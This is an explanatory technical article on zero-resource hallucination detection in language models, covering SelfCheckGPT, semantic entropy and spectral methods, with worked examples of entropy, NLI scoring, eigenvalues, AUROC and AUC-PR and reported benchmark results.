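# Detecting hallucinations in language models: SelfCheckGPT, entropy-based detection and spectral methods compared

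## What a hallucination detector scores and what it needs to see

Language models sometimes write fluent text that is false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucination. For example, a model asked for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, might reply 28.0 when the correct figure is 24.8. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses this reply to illustrate a wrong answer in its benchmark of specialist factual questions. Nothing in the reply's wording shows that the number is wrong.

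A hallucination detector takes a question and a model's answer and returns a number, which should be high when the answer is false. It has to do this without looking up the truth. Anyone with a table of fuel properties could check the coke figure, but detectors are for the many cases where nobody has such a table or the time to consult it. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, call this setting "zero-resource", meaning that the detector has no reference answer, source document or internet access. They note that companies often run language models at a scale where people cannot check every answer, and that random spot checks are unlikely to be enough in high-risk uses. If each answer has a score, reviewers can start with the highest-scoring ones.

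Detection is still needed, even though models have improved. Artificial Analysis, the AI testing firm behind the coke question, now runs a harder version of its benchmark, in which each model answers 3,000 open-answer questions once and without tools, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. On the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the top scorer in late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that when GPT-6.2 Astra fails to answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer 59% of the time, rather than a partial answer or none. The same rate is only 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. Because the questions are deliberately difficult, these rates are a poor guide to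 how often the same models go wrong in ordinary use.

### Confabulations, consistent errors and unfaithful summaries

If a model answers the coke question five times with 28.0, 26.5, 24.8, 31.0 and 22.4, the four false answers are confabulations, which are arbitrary hallucinations that tend to change when the question is asked again. If it answers 28.0 all five times, it is making a consistent error. A single answer of 28.0 is not enough to tell whether it is a confabulation or a consistent error.

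A model can also be unfaithful to a document that the user has supplied. If a report gives the heating value of coke as 24.8 and the model's summary gives 28.0, the summary misstates the report, even if 28.0 is the true value. The natural check is to compare the summary with the report. Bouchard and Chauhan group such comparisons separately from techniques that measure uncertainty. The comparison won't detect an error in the report itself, because a faithful summary repeats it.

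Definitions of hallucination vary in breadth. Bouchard and Chauhan count any content that is not factual. Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, also count text that contradicts itself or fails to meet the user's requirements. In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered that 1.11 is bigger than 1.9. They find it hard to decide whether this is a hallucination or a failure of reasoning. For a detector, that distinction matters less than whether the model would give the same answer again.

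SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and EigenScore, three of the detectors that researchers most often use as baselines, all measure some form of uncertainty, so they target confabulations. They rely on the assumption that a model will answer consistently if it has learned a fact and inconsistently if it has not. Liang and colleagues call a similar hypothesis "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness". The "almost" matters because a model can also be consistently wrong, for example when it has learned a popular misconception from its training data or is repeating a false statement that somebody placed in its prompt.

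### Token probabilities, temperature and entropy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Say that after the words "The capital of Australia is" a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1. (These numbers are invented, like those in the other small examples below, and a real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens.)

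The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. Multiplying penalises long answers, so Bouchard and Chauhan also describe measures that average over the tokens. One is the geometric mean, which here is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. Another is perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean, or about 1.41 here. Perplexity rises as the model becomes less certain.

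These numbers describe a particular string of words, not the probability that the answer is true. "Canberra", "It is Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" make the same claim, but the model splits its probability among them, so each string can look doubtful even when the model assigns nearly all its probability to the claim.

The sampling temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. Starting from the probabilities at temperature 1, a temperature of T raises each of them to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to 1. For the Australian example this gives:

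| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so asking the same question again gives nearly the same answer, even when another token was almost as probable. Detectors that compare repeated answers therefore need a temperature above zero.

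Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is, given the probability of each possibility. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, which means multiplying each probability by its base-2 logarithm, adding the results and changing the sign. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" will usually be right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

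The choice between Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne has an entropy of 1.16 bits at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 it falls to 0.51 bits, although the model is the same. Entropy and other scores that depend on sampling are therefore not comparable across different settings. This is partly why *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets under one protocol. Earlier studies had used different models, prompts and sampling settings, which made their results hard to compare.

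Entropy can also be computed over whole answers. Five replies to the coke question with five different figures have an entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, if each counts as equally likely. Five replies of 28.0 have an entropy of 0, as would five replies of 24.8. For answers longer than a number, a detector first has to decide which ones mean the same thing.

### Deciding whether two answers agree

Many detectors do this with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that takes two texts and labels whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. For example, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" entails "Australia's capital is Canberra", contradicts "Australia's capital is Sydney" and is neutral towards "Canberra has cold winters".

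The order of the two texts matters. "The meeting is on Tuesday morning" entails "The meeting is on Tuesday", but the reverse does not hold, because the meeting might be in the afternoon. A detector that groups answers by meaning therefore checks for entailment in both directions. NLI models return probabilities as well as labels. To measure how strongly two answers conflict, Bouchard and Chauhan run the pair in both orders and average the two contradiction probabilities, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.85.

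An NLI model only compares texts with each other, so it can detect that 28.0 contradicts 24.8 but cannot determine which figure is right. It is also a language model, usually a small one, and its mistakes carry over into the detector's score.

### Hidden states, attention maps and eigenvalues

A language model computes token probabilities by passing text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state for every token, which is a list of numbers that the next layer uses. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. The individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning, but texts with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, so a detector can use them to compare answers without an NLI model.

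Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head produces a grid of weights called an attention map. Each token's row shows how much that token draws on itself and on each token before it, and the weights in a row add up to 1. For the three words "coke burns hot", one head's map might have the rows (1, 0, 0), (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Here "hot" draws mainly on "burns".

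Hidden states and attention maps are far too large to use directly as a score, so spectral methods condense them into eigenvalues. Multiplying a vector (a list of numbers) by a square matrix usually changes the vector's direction, but some vectors stay on the same line and are only scaled. The factor by which such a vector is scaled is an eigenvalue. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) triples (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1.

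These numbers are useful when the matrix is a covariance matrix, which describes how a set of points is spread out. The two 2s are the variances of two measurements, and the 1s measure how far the measurements rise and fall together. The eigenvalues are the variances along the two main directions of the cloud of points, 3 along one diagonal and 1 along the other. If the 1s became 2s, the eigenvalues would be 4 and 0, and all the points would lie on a single line.

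EigenScore applies this to several sampled answers to one question, treating each answer's hidden state as a point. The more similarly the model represents the answers, the tighter the cloud of points and the smaller its eigenvalues. LapEigvals instead treats an attention map as a network of linked tokens. It computes the network's Laplacian, a matrix that describes the links, and passes the eigenvalues of that matrix to a classifier.

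That classifier is a probe, which means it is small and trained on a model's internal signals. The simplest kind multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. With inputs of 0.5 and −1.2 and weights of 2 and −1, the total is 2.2, which the standard logistic function turns into 0.90. To find good weights, a researcher needs answers already marked as correct or hallucinated. A probe can pick up any pattern that separates the two groups, whether or not it reflects uncertainty. In principle, that could include patterns that go with consistent errors, or quirks of the training questions that are no use elsewhere.

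### Levels of access

Which of these signals a detector can use depends on what the model's provider exposes. Li and colleagues sort detectors into three levels:

- Black-box detectors need only the model's text, so they work with any chatbot that will answer the same question several times.
- Grey-box detectors need token probabilities as well. Many commercial interfaces do not supply these, as Bouchard and Chauhan point out.
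- White-box detectors need hidden states, attention maps or other internal signals. In practice that means a model whose weights the user can download, or a detector that the developer runs itself.

The labels vary between papers. Bouchard and Chauhan call methods that use token probabilities "white-box", while Li and colleagues would call them "grey-box".

A method can also belong to more than one level. Semantic entropy groups a model's sampled answers by meaning and measures the entropy across the groups. Li and colleagues class it as grey-box because it can use token probabilities to weight the groups. Bouchard and Chauhan use a version that only counts the answers in each group, so it needs only text.

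| Family | Signal | Access | Generations per question | Labelled data for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking against repeated answers (SelfCheckGPT) | Whether other sampled answers support or contradict the answer | Black-box | The answer plus several samples | No |
| Entropy (semantic entropy) | How widely sampled answers spread over different meanings | Grey-box, or black-box if it only counts answers | Several | No |
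| Spectral, repeated answers (EigenScore) | Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the answers' hidden states | White-box | Several | No |
| Spectral, attention (LapEigvals) | Laplacian eigenvalues of the attention maps | White-box | One | Yes, to train the probe |

The generations column largely shows how much computation each detector needs. A detector that needs ten extra answers makes the model do roughly eleven times the work, and Li and colleagues found that gathering the evidence often takes more computation than anything else a detector does. Scores that come from the token probabilities of a single answer, such as perplexity, add almost no computation. LapEigvals also needs only one answer, but someone must first collect and label training examples.

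Li and colleagues found that more access raises the best performance a detector can reach, but the gains are not reliable from one setting to another.

### Measuring a detector with AUROC

To test a detector, researchers collect answers, label each one as hallucinated or correct, and compare the detector's scores with these labels. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

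With a handful of answers it is easy to work out by hand. Suppose that a detector gives three hallucinated answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct answers the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each hallucinated answer with each correct one makes nine pairs:

| | Correct, 0.7 | Correct, 0.3 | Correct, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, 0.9 | higher | higher | higher |
| Hallucinated, 0.6 | lower | higher | higher |
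| Hallucinated, 0.4 | lower | higher | higher |

The hallucinated answer has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tie would count as half a pair.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six by 100 would leave it at 0.78, even though every score would then be below 0.01. So a score of 0.9 does not mean that an answer has a 90% chance of being false. The direction of the scale does matter. Bouchard and Chauhan's scores measure confidence, so answers that are probably right get high values. Reading them as hallucination scores without reversing them would turn an AUROC of 0.78 into 0.22.

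AUROC also doesn't determine the threshold for flagging an answer. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 flags two of the three hallucinations and one correct answer. A threshold of 0.35 flags all three hallucinations and the same correct answer. The best threshold in practice depends on how common hallucinations are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

Two other features of these tests affect how to interpret a high AUROC. The pairs usually mix answers to different questions, so a detector can do well partly by telling hard questions from easy ones, even if it can't tell a right answer to a hard question from a wrong one. The labels can also be wrong. Li and colleagues have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compare each answer with reference answers and label it as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and they leave abstentions out of the calculation. When GPT-4o-mini mislabels an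 answer, the error lowers the AUROC of a detector that scored the answer correctly.

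## SelfCheckGPT: checking an answer against repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT checks a model's answer for confabulations by sampling many more answers to the same question and comparing them with the first. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) designed it for black-box use with models such as ChatGPT. The method scores each sentence separately, so readers of a long answer can see which parts to doubt.

### The procedure

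1. Ask the question at temperature 0. The reply is the main answer, the one under test.
2. Ask the same question N more times at temperature 1. Manakul and colleagues drew 20 of these samples.
3. Split the main answer into sentences.
4. Compare each sentence with each sample. Most versions give a number near 0 if the two agree and near 1 if they do not.
5. Average each sentence's numbers over all the samples.

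Suppose the main answer is "Coke comes from heating coal without air. Coke has a heating value of 28.0 million Btu per short ton." Of five samples, two also give 28.0, and the others give 24.8, 26.5 and 31.0. For the second sentence, an NLI model might return contradiction scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.95. Their average is 0.57, close to the share of samples that disagree (0.6). The first sentence, which all five samples support, might score 0.03.

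Manakul and colleagues score the whole answer by averaging its sentence scores, which gives 0.30 here. Li and colleagues use the highest sentence score, which is 0.57. The difference grows with the answer's length. If an answer has seven sentences at 0.03 and one at 0.57, the average is only 0.10, while the maximum is still 0.57. The average is better for estimating how much of an answer is false, and the maximum is better for detecting whether any of it is false.

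### Five ways to compare a sentence with a sample

Manakul and colleagues tried five versions of the comparison in step 4.

**BERTScore** measures how similar two sentences are, using a language model's numerical representations of their words. For each sample, SelfCheckGPT finds the sentence most similar to the one under test. It averages these highest similarity scores and subtracts the average from 1. The weakness is that sentences that differ only in a number, such as 28.0 and 24.8, can still score as very similar.

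**Question answering** turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions, such as "What is the heating value of coke?" with 28.0 among four options. A separate model answers each question using the main answer and then using each sample, and the score rises with the number of mismatches. With three mismatches and two matches, the fraction of mismatches is 0.6, but SelfCheckGPT uses a formula derived from Bayes' theorem that gives 0.8. The formula gives less weight to a sample that does not seem to contain an answer to the question.

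**The n-gram version** counts short runs of tokens. Its most successful form, the unigram version, counts single tokens. This form pools the main answer with the samples, estimates each token's probability from how often it occurs, and scores a sentence by its rarest token. If the pool has 1,000 tokens and the sentence's rarest token, "28.0", occurs three times, its probability is 0.003 and the score is −ln 0.003, or about 5.8. If all six answers had given 28.0, the score would be about 5.1. The scores can exceed 1, and a harmless but unusual word can raise them.

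**NLI** uses the sample as the first text and the sentence as the second. The NLI model computes a raw score, or logit, for each of its three labels. SelfCheckGPT keeps only the logits for entailment (z_e) and contradiction (z_c):

P(contradiction) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

If z_c is 2.2 higher than z_e, this gives 0.90. The sentence's score is the average over the N samples:

S_NLI = (1/N) Σ P(contradiction)

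**Prompting** asks a large language model whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. If x is the value for one sample, the sentence's score is:

S_prompt = (1/N) Σ x

The coke sentence would get two 0s and three 1s, for a score of 0.6. GPT-3 replied "Yes" or "No" 98% of the time, but Manakul and colleagues found that weaker models, including the original LLaMA, could not make the comparison reliably.

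### The test on GPT-3's biographies

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people. They took the subjects from WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies, and used only the longest fifth of its articles to avoid very obscure ones. Annotators judged 40% of the 1,908 sentences to be entirely hallucinated, 33% partly false and 27% accurate. Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences independently and agreed substantially on whether each was accurate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

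The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUC-PR. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a sentence raises recall but usually lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect detector.

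Unlike AUROC, AUC-PR depends on how common false sentences are. In the AUROC example, the hallucinated answers scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the correct ones scored 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The thresholds that catch one, two and three hallucinations have precisions of 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and their average, a common estimate of the area, is 0.81. If there were three hallucinated answers at each of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 instead of one, 75% of the answers would be hallucinated. The precisions would then be 1, 6/7 and 9/10, and the area would rise to 0.92, while the AUROC would stay at 0.78.

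For the same reason, random scores give an AUC-PR of about 0.73 on the GPT-3 passages, where 73% of sentences are at least partly false. Manakul and colleagues therefore also tested two harder tasks. The first was finding the accurate sentences, where random scores give 0.27. The second was finding entirely hallucinated sentences after excluding the 32 passages that GPT-3 had fabricated throughout, where random scores give 0.30. They also compared each passage's average score with the average of its human labels.

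| Method | False sentences | Entirely false, in mixed passages | Accurate sentences | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.730 | 0.297 | 0.270 | – |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, average | 0.832 | 0.389 | 0.540 | 0.570 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, least likely token | 0.875 | 0.359 | 0.505 | 0.578 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.820 | 0.460 | 0.442 | 0.582 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 0.843 | 0.401 | 0.481 | 0.611 |
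| SelfCheckGPT, unigram | 0.856 | 0.410 | 0.585 | 0.647 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 0.925 | 0.452 | 0.661 | 0.741 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 0.934 | 0.532 | 0.671 | 0.783 |

NLI and prompting beat the token probabilities in every column. None of the other three versions finds false sentences as well as the probability of GPT-3's least likely token does, and BERTScore and question answering are worse than both baselines at finding accurate sentences. All three have the advantage of needing only text. Manakul and colleagues also estimated the probabilities with another model, LLaMA-30B, as someone without access to GPT-3's own might do, but the best correlation with human labels was only 0.36.

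Prompting's score of 0.934 is less impressive than it looks because guessing gets 0.730. The 0.532 in mixed passages better shows how well the method separates entirely false sentences from the rest. The tested model was also wrong far more often than current models are. At Claude Fable 5.2's error rate of about 12% on Artificial Analysis's benchmark, guessing would have an AUC-PR of only 0.12.

If a reliable source is available, comparing the answer with it is a better check than comparing it with repeated answers. Manakul and colleagues tested this by replacing the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. With prompting, the AUC-PR for false sentences hardly changed (0.936), but in mixed passages it rose from 0.532 to 0.653, and the correlation with human labels rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Forbes, Katlana and Ortiz (2023), in *Metric Ensembles for Hallucination Detection*,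 reran the unigram version on the same passages and got a correlation of 0.60. When they instead gave GPT-4 the source article and asked it to score each passage for consistency, the correlation was 0.89.

### Number of samples and temperature

More samples improve the scores, but by less and less. When ChatGPT did the prompted comparison, cutting the samples from 20 to 4 lowered the correlation with human labels only from 0.783 to 0.765. The n-gram versions needed the most samples before they levelled off. Using very few samples also makes the scores coarse. With four samples and yes-or-no replies, a sentence can score only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so many sentences tie and there are few thresholds to choose from.

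The result also depends on which model does the comparing. When GPT-3 checked its own passages with four samples, the correlation was 0.731, slightly below ChatGPT's 0.765. The two models gave different answers in 18% of 7,632 comparisons.

The evidence on temperature is mixed. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) tested SelfCheckGPT on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with the small model Llama-3.2-3B. The AUROC rose from 0.842 at temperature 0.6 to 0.862 at 0.8 and 0.874 at 1.0. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compared temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 for detectors that use sampled answers. Higher temperatures made the answers more varied, but some of the extra variety was unrelated to hallucination. AUROC did not consistently improve, and the best setting depended on the dataset. Temperature 1 is a reasonable default, but anyone with labelled answers from their own use can test a few settings.

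### Sentences or single facts

A sentence can contain both true and false claims, which is why a third of the GPT-3 sentences fell into the "partly false" group. A single score for the sentence does not show which claim is wrong. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) splits answers into three-part facts, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). In its simplest version, a language model extracts the facts from the main answer and from every sample, and each fact's score is the share of samples that lack it. A fact that appears in two samples out of five scores 0.6.

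Checking individual facts did about as well as the leading sampling methods at scoring sentences, and it was more useful for correcting them. When Sawczyn and colleagues gave a model the list of suspect facts and asked it to fix the text, factual content rose by 35.5% over a baseline, compared with 10.6% when they gave it SelfCheckGPT's suspect sentences.

Researchers have also used agreement between sampled answers to train models. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) builds on a method that breaks sampled answers into facts and groups the facts that match. A larger group indicates a more reliable fact, and the training procedure uses this agreement to choose which answers the model should learn to prefer.

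Users do not always want an answer checked in smaller units. In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) describe a model that was asked which White House office building used to be the State, War, and Navy Building. The model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, but added that it was built in 1952, when it was actually built between 1871 and 1888. Their fact-level detector flagged the answer because of the date, although the benchmark's label was "correct". Someone who needs only the name can check only whether the samples name the same person, place or thing as the main answer, as *Do I Really Know?* (2026) does.

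### The cost of checking every sentence

Step 4 adds computation beyond drawing the samples, because it compares every sentence with every sample. The GPT-3 passages average eight sentences, so 20 samples require about 160 comparisons per passage. Checking all 1,908 sentences took 38,160 comparisons, which Manakul and colleagues estimated would cost about $200 with GPT-3 and $20 with ChatGPT at 2023 prices. For practical use they recommended NLI, which is nearly as accurate as prompting and runs on a small classifier.

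The table shows what checking one such passage requires once the 20 samples are ready. The FactSelfCheck rows follow from the method's procedure and the roughly 23 facts per passage that Sawczyn and colleagues extracted.

| Method | Work per passage, after sampling |
|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, unigram | Counting tokens, with no model calls |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 160 runs of a small classifier |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 160 short calls to a large model |
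| FactSelfCheck, share of samples that lack each fact | About 30 longer calls to extract facts |
| FactSelfCheck, each fact against each sample's text | About 470 calls |

Finer checking therefore does not necessarily require more calls. Extracting the facts from each sample once takes fewer calls than asking about every sentence separately, though each extraction has to produce much more text than a "Yes" or "No".

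ConFactCheck, a detector by Gupta and colleagues, checks individual facts instead of resampling the whole answer. It picks out names, numbers and other key facts, writes a question about each one, and has the model answer these questions at low temperature. GPT-4.1-mini then judges whether the replies match the original. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, ConFactCheck took 3.8 model calls on average and 9.5 seconds with Llama-3.1-8B. SelfCheckGPT with 20 samples took 13.4 seconds using prompting and 58.9 seconds using question answering.

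ConFactCheck and SelfCheckGPT with prompting had similar accuracy overall. In eight comparisons across four datasets and two models, SelfCheckGPT had the higher AUC-PR in four, ConFactCheck in three, and they tied in one. However, ConFactCheck also needs token probabilities for a step that tests how confident the model was in its replies.

Another way to save computation is to reuse text across samples. Repeated answers have much of their text in common, and the pipeline in *Decoding Memories* (2025) avoids generating it again. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, this changed SelfCheckGPT's AUROC by between −0.039 and +0.021, with a gain in six. Lower temperatures allow more reuse but reduce the variation that the detector relies on, so the pipeline uses a temperature of 0.8 as a compromise.

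### Withholding inconsistent answers

A developer can use the score to decide whether to show an answer. In *Do I Really Know?*, the model returns the main answer if at least half of the samples support it and otherwise abstains.

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested a similar rule on Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters and is available to app developers. They drew five samples and compared only the final answers rather than individual sentences. This gave an AUROC of 0.749 on TriviaQA and 0.789 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Asking the model how confident it was gave 0.529 and 0.519, barely better than guessing. The best signal from a single answer was response length on GSM8K, which reached 0.680. Most of the benefit of sampling came from the first five samples.

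On questions with a false premise, such as ones about things that do not exist, the rule cut the share that the model answered confidently from 75% to 2.6%. On ordinary factual questions, it raised the accuracy of the remaining answers from 43% to 83%, but the model answered only 28% of the questions. On the test's 103 questions, that works out to 24 right answers out of 29 given, compared with 44 right answers without the rule. Losing those 20 right answers may be worthwhile in a medical app, but probably not in a quiz game.

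### Where the comparison goes wrong

Drawing more samples doesn't help SelfCheckGPT catch an error that the model repeats every time. If the main answer and all 20 samples give 28.0 for the heating value of coke, the sentence scores close to 0 and isn't flagged, even if that value is wrong. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing model safety, and *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) both list this as a limitation.

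One response is to vary the question or the model. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) describes a method called SAC³ that rewords the question and puts it to other models. According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), MetaQA, which also varies the question, outperformed SelfCheckGPT. Rewording can help if the error depends on the question's wording, and a second model can help if it has not learned the same falsehood, but neither is certain to.

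The opposite problem is a true detail that the model seldom mentions. SelfCheckGPT with prompting and FactSelfCheck both treat a sample that omits the detail as if it contradicted it. Suppose a biography correctly says that a chemist played the cello, but only one of the 20 samples mentions it. SelfCheckGPT with prompting scores the sentence 0.95 because the other 19 samples don't support it. FactSelfCheck also scores the fact 0.95, which is the share of samples that lack it.

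NLI has a "neutral" label for this case, but SelfCheckGPT's formula leaves it out. If a sample does not mention the cello and the logits are 4 for neutral, 0 for contradiction and −1 for entailment, the formula uses only the last two and gives 0.73, which looks like a fairly strong contradiction. Li and colleagues' version uses the probability of contradiction among all three labels, which would be 0.02 here. This version is less likely to flag true but rare details, but it can also miss an invented detail that appears in only one answer. Two detectors called "SelfCheckGPT with NLI" can therefore give very different scores to the same sentence.

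Questions with many right answers cause false alarms too. If someone asks for a novel by Charles Dickens, the main answer might be *Bleak House* and the samples *Hard Times*, *Oliver Twist* and *Little Dorrit*. All four are correct, but in a prompted comparison none of the samples supports the main answer. Requests for advice, examples or stories cause the same problem. SelfCheckGPT works best on questions with one right answer and on passages where the same facts should appear each time.

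### Mathematics

The NLI version does badly on mathematics problems, even though they usually have one right answer. In *SelfCheckAgent*, a framework later renamed SelfCheck-Eval, Muhammed, Rabby and Auer (2025) tested detectors on 998 of GPT-4o's answers to problems from AIME, a competition for American high-school students. The answers were 86% non-factual, so guessing gets an AUC-PR of about 0.86 for false answers and 0.14 for correct ones. SelfCheckGPT with NLI scored 0.876 and 0.175. The 0.876 is hardly better than guessing, even though it is not far below the method's 0.925 on the biographies.

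Prompting GPT-3.5 did much better, with 0.957 for false answers and 0.570 for correct ones. This suggests that the problem is mainly how the answers are compared, rather than the idea of looking for inconsistency. NLI models learn mostly from pairs of ordinary sentences, so they have little basis for judging whether a line of algebra contradicts a solution that takes a different route. Pandey and colleagues got 0.789 on GSM8K by comparing only the final answers. GSM8K problems are much easier than AIME's, so the results are not directly comparable. But when the answer is a single number, comparing final answers is simpler than checking every sentence and needs no NLI model.

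## Entropy: measuring how far a model's answers differ in meaning

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's sampled answers are spread across different meanings. It developed from simpler entropy scores that treat two wordings of the same claim as different answers.

### Entropy of tokens and of whole answers

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. For the choice between Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, it was 1.16 bits, or 0.80 nats. Most papers on semantic entropy use natural logarithms, which give nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Averaging the token entropies over an answer gives a score that needs only one generation.

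Sequence entropy treats each complete answer as one possible outcome:

H = −Σ p(s) ln p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of answer s, and the sum runs over every answer the model could write. These are too many to list, so a detector samples some answers and averages −ln p(s) over them.

Long answers inflate this average, because every extra token lowers p(s). For a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, −ln p(s) is 1.02. For an answer four times as long that repeats this pattern, it is 4.09. Length normalisation divides −ln p(s) by the number of tokens, which gives 0.34 in both cases. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), who introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*, found that normalising made a large difference on CoQA, where the questions are about supplied passages and the answers vary in length, but no difference on TriviaQA, where nearly all the answers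 are very short.

Length normalisation doesn't help with paraphrases. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sets of answers to "What is the capital of France?":

| Answers and their probabilities | Entropy over strings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Paris 0.5, Rome 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Paris 0.5, It's Paris 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

In the second row the model puts 90% of its probability on Paris, but the entropy over strings is as high as when it splits its probability between Paris and Rome. Token entropy has the same weakness. The first token's entropy is high because it is uncertain whether the answer starts with "Paris" or "It", even though both lead to the same claim.

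### Semantic entropy step by step

1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten at temperature 1 for *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the study in *Nature* that made the method widely known.
2. Use an NLI model or a prompted language model to test whether two answers entail each other. Attach the question to both answers first, because "Paris" on its own makes no claim.
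3. Build clusters. Compare each new answer with the first member of each existing cluster. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that cluster. If it matches none of them, it starts its own.
4. Give each cluster a probability, by adding up its answers' probabilities or by counting its answers.
5. Compute the entropy over the clusters: SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) is the probability of cluster c.

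With counting, ten answers give these results:

| Ten sampled answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All with the same meaning | −1 ln 1 | 0 |
| Clusters of 6, 3 and 1 | −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.90 |
| All with different meanings | −10 × (0.1 ln 0.1) | 2.30 |

The maximum entropy rises with the number of samples, from 1.61 for five answers to 2.30 for ten, so a threshold chosen for one number of samples won't suit another.

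Clustering usually adds little computation. For ten answers, step 3 makes from nine comparisons, if they all agree, to 45, if they all differ, and runs each comparison in two directions. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, an NLI model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and note that one comparison takes less time than generating a single token with a large model. They also labelled 300 generations by hand and found that the clustering test was right for 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

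Semantic entropy gives one score per question. When ten answers split by meaning into clusters of 6, 3 and 1, the score is 0.90 whether the user sees an answer from the largest cluster or the single outlier. Farquhar and colleagues therefore generate a separate main answer at temperature 0.1, which will usually express the most common meaning. SelfCheckGPT, by contrast, would give the outlier a higher score than an answer from the largest cluster.

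### Adding probabilities or counting answers

The standard (grey-box) version of semantic entropy adds up the length-normalised probabilities of the sampled answers in each cluster, then divides each total by the sum over all clusters so that the results sum to 1. Suppose that the answers in the clusters of 6, 3 and 1 have normalised probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 each. The cluster totals are 4.8, 1.5 and 0.2, which become 0.74, 0.23 and 0.03 after division. The entropy is 0.67, compared with 0.90 when the answers are only counted, because the model gave less probability to the rarer answers.

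Farquhar and colleagues developed the discrete version, which counts answers, because GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities at the time. They found it performed about as well as the standard version.

Kuhn and colleagues' original paper uses another formula, the unweighted average of −ln P(c) over the clusters, so a meaning that appeared once counts as much as one that appeared six times. For cluster probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this gives 1.34. Raw scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula.

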